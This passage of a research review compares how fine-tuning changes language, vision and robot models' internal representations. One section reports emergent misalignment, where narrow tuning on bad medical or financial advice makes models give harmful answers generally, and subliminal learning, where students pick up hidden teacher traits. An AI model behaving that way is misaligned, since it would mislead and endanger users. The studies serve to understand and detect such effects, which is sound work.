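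Relearning gives clearer evidence that earlier training left a specific trace. When Plantinga and colleagues later trained the networks on German, those previously trained on it reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than French-only networks, and in 12.8 per cent fewer than networks that had started with English. Exchanging the first four layers between a switched network and a French-only one reduced this advantage more than exchanging later layers did. Separately trained networks can therefore have representations that are almost indistinguishable by a similarity score and still respond differently to further training.

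Retraining brought the speech networks close to networks with a different training history, whereas Yang and Park's city networks could not merge their two maps. The training schedules may explain the difference. The speech networks switched languages long before they had mastered the first one, then spent more time on the second. The city networks were pretrained for 656,000 steps, then trained further for a much shorter time. The second language was also as broad a dataset as the first, so the speech result may not carry over to fine-tuning on a single narrow task.

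## Narrow fine-tuning in pretrained language and robot models

Most of the controlled experiments used small networks and artificial training data. Developers pretrain large models on much broader data, then fine-tune them for tasks as different as translation and moving a robot arm. Studies of these models usually compare a fine-tuned model with its base or with another model tuned from the same base. They rarely compare models whose bases were trained separately.

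### Change by layer

Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer language model. Each copy learned to translate Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu into English, or English into one of those languages, from about 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. The table gives the CKA of the activations on the translated text. Siblings are models that all translate into English or all translate out of it.

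| Layers | Into English: base and tuned | Into English: siblings | Out of English: base and tuned | Out of English: siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 12–27 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 28–36 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 36 only | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the early layers. In the later layers, the fine-tuned models resembled one another more than they resembled the base, so they must share part of the change. If two of them had moved away from the base in unrelated directions, their CKA with each other would be roughly the product of their CKAs with the base. For layers 28 to 36 of the models translating out of English, that would be 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41, but the measured value is 0.80.

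The exception is the final layer of models that write different languages. On the English sentences these models read, the siblings' final layers still had a CKA of at least 0.95 with each other, but only about 0.60 with the base. The siblings had therefore changed in nearly the same way where their data shared English, and differently where they had to produce different languages.

The averages for layers 28 to 36 are hard to reconcile with the scores for single layers. For models writing English, layers 34 and 35 both score above 0.9 against the base, so layers 28 to 33 would have to average about 0.63 for the overall mean to be 0.71. The ranking of the comparisons is probably more reliable than the exact values.

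Gain and colleagues also merged the weights of siblings into single models, which works only if the siblings' internal computations are compatible. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

| Languages | Base | Best merged model | Separate specialists | One model tuned on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Indian languages into English | 10.8 | 22.1 | 32.6 | 17.9 |
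| English into four Indian languages | 2.3 | 3.6 | 18.2 | 11.2 |
| English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian | 19.4 | 20.9 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Merging preserved much more of the gain when the sibling models wrote in the same language. The last row shows that one model can write in all four languages as well as four specialists can. A representation adequate for all four therefore exists, but models tuned on one language each do not learn it in a form that merging can use. But merging is a stricter test than CKA, because it can fail even if the representations differ only by a rotation.

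Other tasks produce a similar pattern. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-chat on movie-review sentiment, two kinds of reading comprehension, medical exam questions and English–French translation. The copies stayed similar in the early layers and diverged in the deeper ones. Models tuned on sentiment and reading comprehension stayed closer in the middle and upper layers than models tuned on medical questions and translation. The fine-tuning used *LoRA*, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, so the pattern does not depend on updating every weight.

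Wang and colleagues also tuned one model on all five datasets in turn. Its accuracy on sentiment, the first task, fell from 96 to 15 per cent. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50 per cent, so forgetting how to recognise sentiment probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The last dataset required multiple-choice letters as answers, so the model may have stopped answering in the form the sentiment test expected.

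The differences between tuned robot policies look even smaller. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared four versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Each version was trained on a different suite of ten simulated tasks. Given the same images, their mean activations had cosine similarities of 0.998 to 0.999 in a middle layer and 0.973 to 0.992 in the last of the 32 layers. The last-layer similarity was lower, at 0.917 to 0.938, between OpenVLA-OFT and the original OpenVLA, which outputs movements as discrete tokens instead of continuous values. The output format therefore affected the late layers more than the choice of tasks did.

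A component that all inputs share can push cosine similarity close to 1, so these similarities are not comparable with CKA scores. Suppose the toy network A and its version with swapped corners each had a third unit that always equals 100. Their cosine similarity would be at least 0.9998 for every input, although one has lost the size direction. CKA would still be 0.94, because it subtracts each unit's mean first. The robot results therefore show that the versions share their dominant activations, but they are weak evidence about how each version arranges different scenes.

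The layers that change most during fine-tuning also may not be the ones that matter most for the new task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tuned four language models for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated the importance of each internal connection by how much the output would change if the connection's signal came from a version of the input with the relevant words masked. How the important components were distributed across layers was largely unrelated to where *attention patterns*, which determine how much a model draws on each token, had changed most. Measuring similarity layer by layer therefore shows where tuning altered a model, but not where the model performs the new task.

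Li and colleagues also found larger changes in smaller models. The average KL divergence between attention patterns before and after tuning was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and below 1 in Llama-2-7B. The two models are from different generations, so size may not be the only reason.

### Which concepts a model gets right

A fine-tuned model can look far more different from its base when the two are compared by their answers. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how strongly people experience a concept through each of six senses and five parts of the body. They treat these 11 ratings as the model's representation of the concept, so their results concern outputs, not activations.

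One copy of the model was fine-tuned on human ratings of 2,358 English words and another on ratings of the Dutch equivalents. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses. The copies were then tested on other words by correlating how similar concepts were in each model's ratings with how similar they were in human ratings. On English words, the correlation was 0.19 for the base model, 0.72 for the English-tuned copy and 0.58 for the Dutch-tuned copy.

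Wu and colleagues ranked the concepts by how closely each model's ratings matched human ratings. The base model's ranking was almost uncorrelated with the English-tuned copy's (−0.05) and slightly negatively correlated with the Dutch-tuned copy's (−0.15), so tuning greatly changed which concepts the model rated most like humans did. The English and Dutch copies' rankings correlated at 0.37, so tuning in the two languages had partly similar effects. A third copy, tuned on multiple-choice questions about the senses, largely kept the base model's ranking (0.66).

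They interpret the reshuffling as a reorganisation of the model's conceptual space, but a small change near the output could also produce it. Suppose the base model gives every concept a visual rating of 1, so it is most accurate on concepts that people also rate near 1. If fine-tuning teaches it to use the whole scale, its remaining errors will have other causes and the ranking of concepts by accuracy will change, even if the activations already contained all the necessary information. The result is therefore compatible with small changes in most layers. The agreement between the two languages also comes from a sibling comparison, between copies that learned about the same concepts.

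### A readable trace on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a distinctive mark even on inputs that have nothing to do with the new data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 tuned language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The tuning had taught them, for example, false facts about baking, bad medical advice, or a secret word for a guessing game. The researchers detected the traces as follows:

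1. Run the base and the tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the base's activations from the tuned model's, and average the difference over the samples separately for each token position. Call the result δ.
3. Insert a multiple of δ into the model's activations at the end of a prompt made of repeated tokens, and record which tokens the model predicts next.
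4. Add a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations while it responds to everyday requests, and compare the resulting text with the tuning data.

On average, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens from the third step were related to the tuning data, depending on the model and the type of tuning. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The text from the fourth step closely resembled the tuning data.

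Minder and colleagues also gave these activation results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five test prompts per model, the agent identified the broad purpose of the tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the activation results identified it for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

CKA can miss such a trace. If tuning adds the same vector to the activations for every input, subtracting the mean removes it, and the CKA between the tuned model and its base stays at 1. The inputs keep the same arrangement, so a direction that a researcher had found for size would still work. A readable trace therefore does not imply that the two models have become less linearly equivalent.

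The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Because every tuning example concerns the same topic, a model can lower its loss by encoding that topic all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the base:

h_new = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_tuned

Here P projects a vector onto the direction of δ. The replacement raised the loss on the tuning data in all three models tested, so the trace helped on that data. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in a Qwen and a Llama model, as one would expect from overfitting. In a Gemma model, that loss rose slightly, about as much as when the researchers replaced other directions, so the result is inconclusive.

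Minder and colleagues weakened the trace by adding up to 80,000 samples of web text to the 40,000 tuning documents. One web sample for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model. Because the number of narrow documents stayed the same, the trace must depend on the other data used in tuning. Consistent with this, broad tuning for conversation left little or no detectable trace.

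### Different harmful datasets, one direction

A model tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models tuned on different narrow harmful datasets acquire nearly the same internal direction. Nadaf measured this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), using three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct tuned respectively on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Tuning had shifted their activations in directions with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly generated changes of the same kind.

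All three models started from the same checkpoint, so this result shows only that different datasets cause similar updates to a shared starting point. It doesn't show that narrow data would lead models with different starting points to converge.

Nadaf's other experiments suggest why starting from the same base model matters. Nadaf ran the untuned model on identical responses after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations defined a small subspace for each of four domains, including code and medicine. These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The base model therefore already had a common representation of reckless speakers across these domains before any harmful tuning.

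Removing this representation from the activations during tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the representation to the untuned model raised the share from zero to as much as 45.4 per cent. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have blocked all of the harmful training, not just its spread to other topics. Still, the simplest explanation for the similarity of 0.90 is that all three datasets strengthen something the base model already represents.

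The base model only partly determines how a fine-tuned model behaves. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tuned 32-billion-parameter models on several narrow datasets and scored how harmless their answers were to individual questions. The activations on a question before tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in these scores. Models tuned on different datasets did not score almost the same on every question, as Zhang and colleagues point out they would if only the base model mattered.

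Fine-tuning shifted activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and the two sets of shifts overlapped moderately or highly. This fits the finding that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves a trace in a model's activations on ordinary text.

### Changes that carry over between separate bases

Testing whether fine-tuning has the same effect on separately pretrained models requires a way to compare changes in different coordinates. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, propose one for models that embed both images and text. Such a model classifies an image by finding the class name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. For image xᵢ and prompt pⱼ, they record how much tuning changes this similarity:

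Dᵢⱼ = f_tuned(xᵢ)·g(pⱼ) − f_base(xᵢ)·g(pⱼ)

All embeddings have length 1, and tuning changes only the image encoder f. The matrix D has one row per image and one column per prompt, whatever the model's width, so matrices from different models can be compared directly. This example uses made-up numbers for a single photograph of a cat.

| Model | Similarity to "cat", before and after | Similarity to "dog", before and after | Change |
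|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25, 0.35 | 0.24, 0.15 | (0.10, −0.09) |
| Second | 0.10, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.06 | (0.08, −0.06) |

The two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.996, although the models started from different values.

Across six families of models and eight classification tasks, the changes from fine-tuning different models on the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, while those from fine-tuning the same model on different tasks averaged 0.23. On average, the task therefore influenced the change more than the model did. There were exceptions, such as two tasks with satellite and aerial images, which produced changes with a similarity of 0.57 in the same model. Changes with a similarity of 0.47 can also still differ greatly. If each change is the sum of a common part and an unrelated part specific to the model, the two parts are about equally large.

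Park and Cho then transferred changes from one model to another. They looked for a matrix A such that replacing each image embedding f in the target model with (I + αA)f, where α is a fixed strength, would reproduce the source's matrix D. Finding A takes one least-squares calculation and requires neither the source's weights nor any labels. Transferring two tasks from two other models raised the target's accuracy on those tasks by 18.1 and 11.6 percentage points. These gains were 80 and 74 per cent of those achieved with matrices from the target's own fine-tuning. Random matrices of the same size transferred nothing.

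This is the most direct evidence that narrow fine-tuning has a common effect across base models, but it concerns scores for images and class names, not the arrangement of activations. Some agreement is also almost inevitable, because any successful tuning on the same labels raises the score of the correct class relative to the others. D therefore contains information about the labels even though the transfer does not use them directly, and some of the gains may come from passing on this information.

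Two models can also change in similar ways without moving closer together. In the example, the gap between the models' scores for "cat" grows from 0.15 to 0.17, even though their changes are almost parallel.

Experiments on *subliminal learning* by Cloud and colleagues (2025) point in the other direction. A student model can acquire a teacher model's trait by training on data from the teacher that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, a student can acquire a preference for cats from lists of numbers generated by a teacher with that preference. The trait passes mainly between models that started from the same base model.

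A short calculation suggests why the start matters. Suppose the student has the weights θ and the teacher has the weights θ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J contain the derivatives of the outputs on some input with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by an amount proportional to JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is proportional to

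Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. If the student has a different base, the outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the argument no longer applies.

The two results are compatible because they involve different information. Park and Cho describe a change by its effect on the task's images and class names, which any of their models can interpret. Lists of numbers have no such connection to cats, so what the student learns from them depends on how it and the teacher are built. Fine-tuning can thus have some effects that another base model can reproduce and others that depend on the particular starting weights.

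### The missing comparison

None of these studies tunes many independently pretrained models on data of graded breadth and measures how similar the models are to one another before and after. Three of them include part of this design:

- Minder and colleagues varied the breadth of the data, but compared each tuned model only with its base.
- Nadaf spread a fixed amount of harmful data over one or four domains, but used a single base and measured behaviour. The share of misaligned answers was 27 per cent with four domains and averaged 15 per cent with one, a difference that could be due to chance.
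- Park and Cho used six families of models, but tuned each model on one task at a time and compared the changes instead of the resulting representations.

The ten Pythia training runs would suit the full experiment. A researcher could tune each on the same number of tokens from one topic, from ten topics, and from general text. Tuning on general text would show how much of any effect comes from additional training alone. The similarity scores should cover the narrow topic and unrelated text, because models could become more alike on one and less alike on the other. The scores should include CKA and the error of a linear map between the models on new inputs.

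If fine-tuning on narrow data makes the models' representations less alike, their similarity on unrelated text should fall most after tuning on a single topic. That similarity should hardly change if narrow tuning only leaves existing differences in place, as the linear analysis of feature distortion suggests for directions absent from the tuning data.
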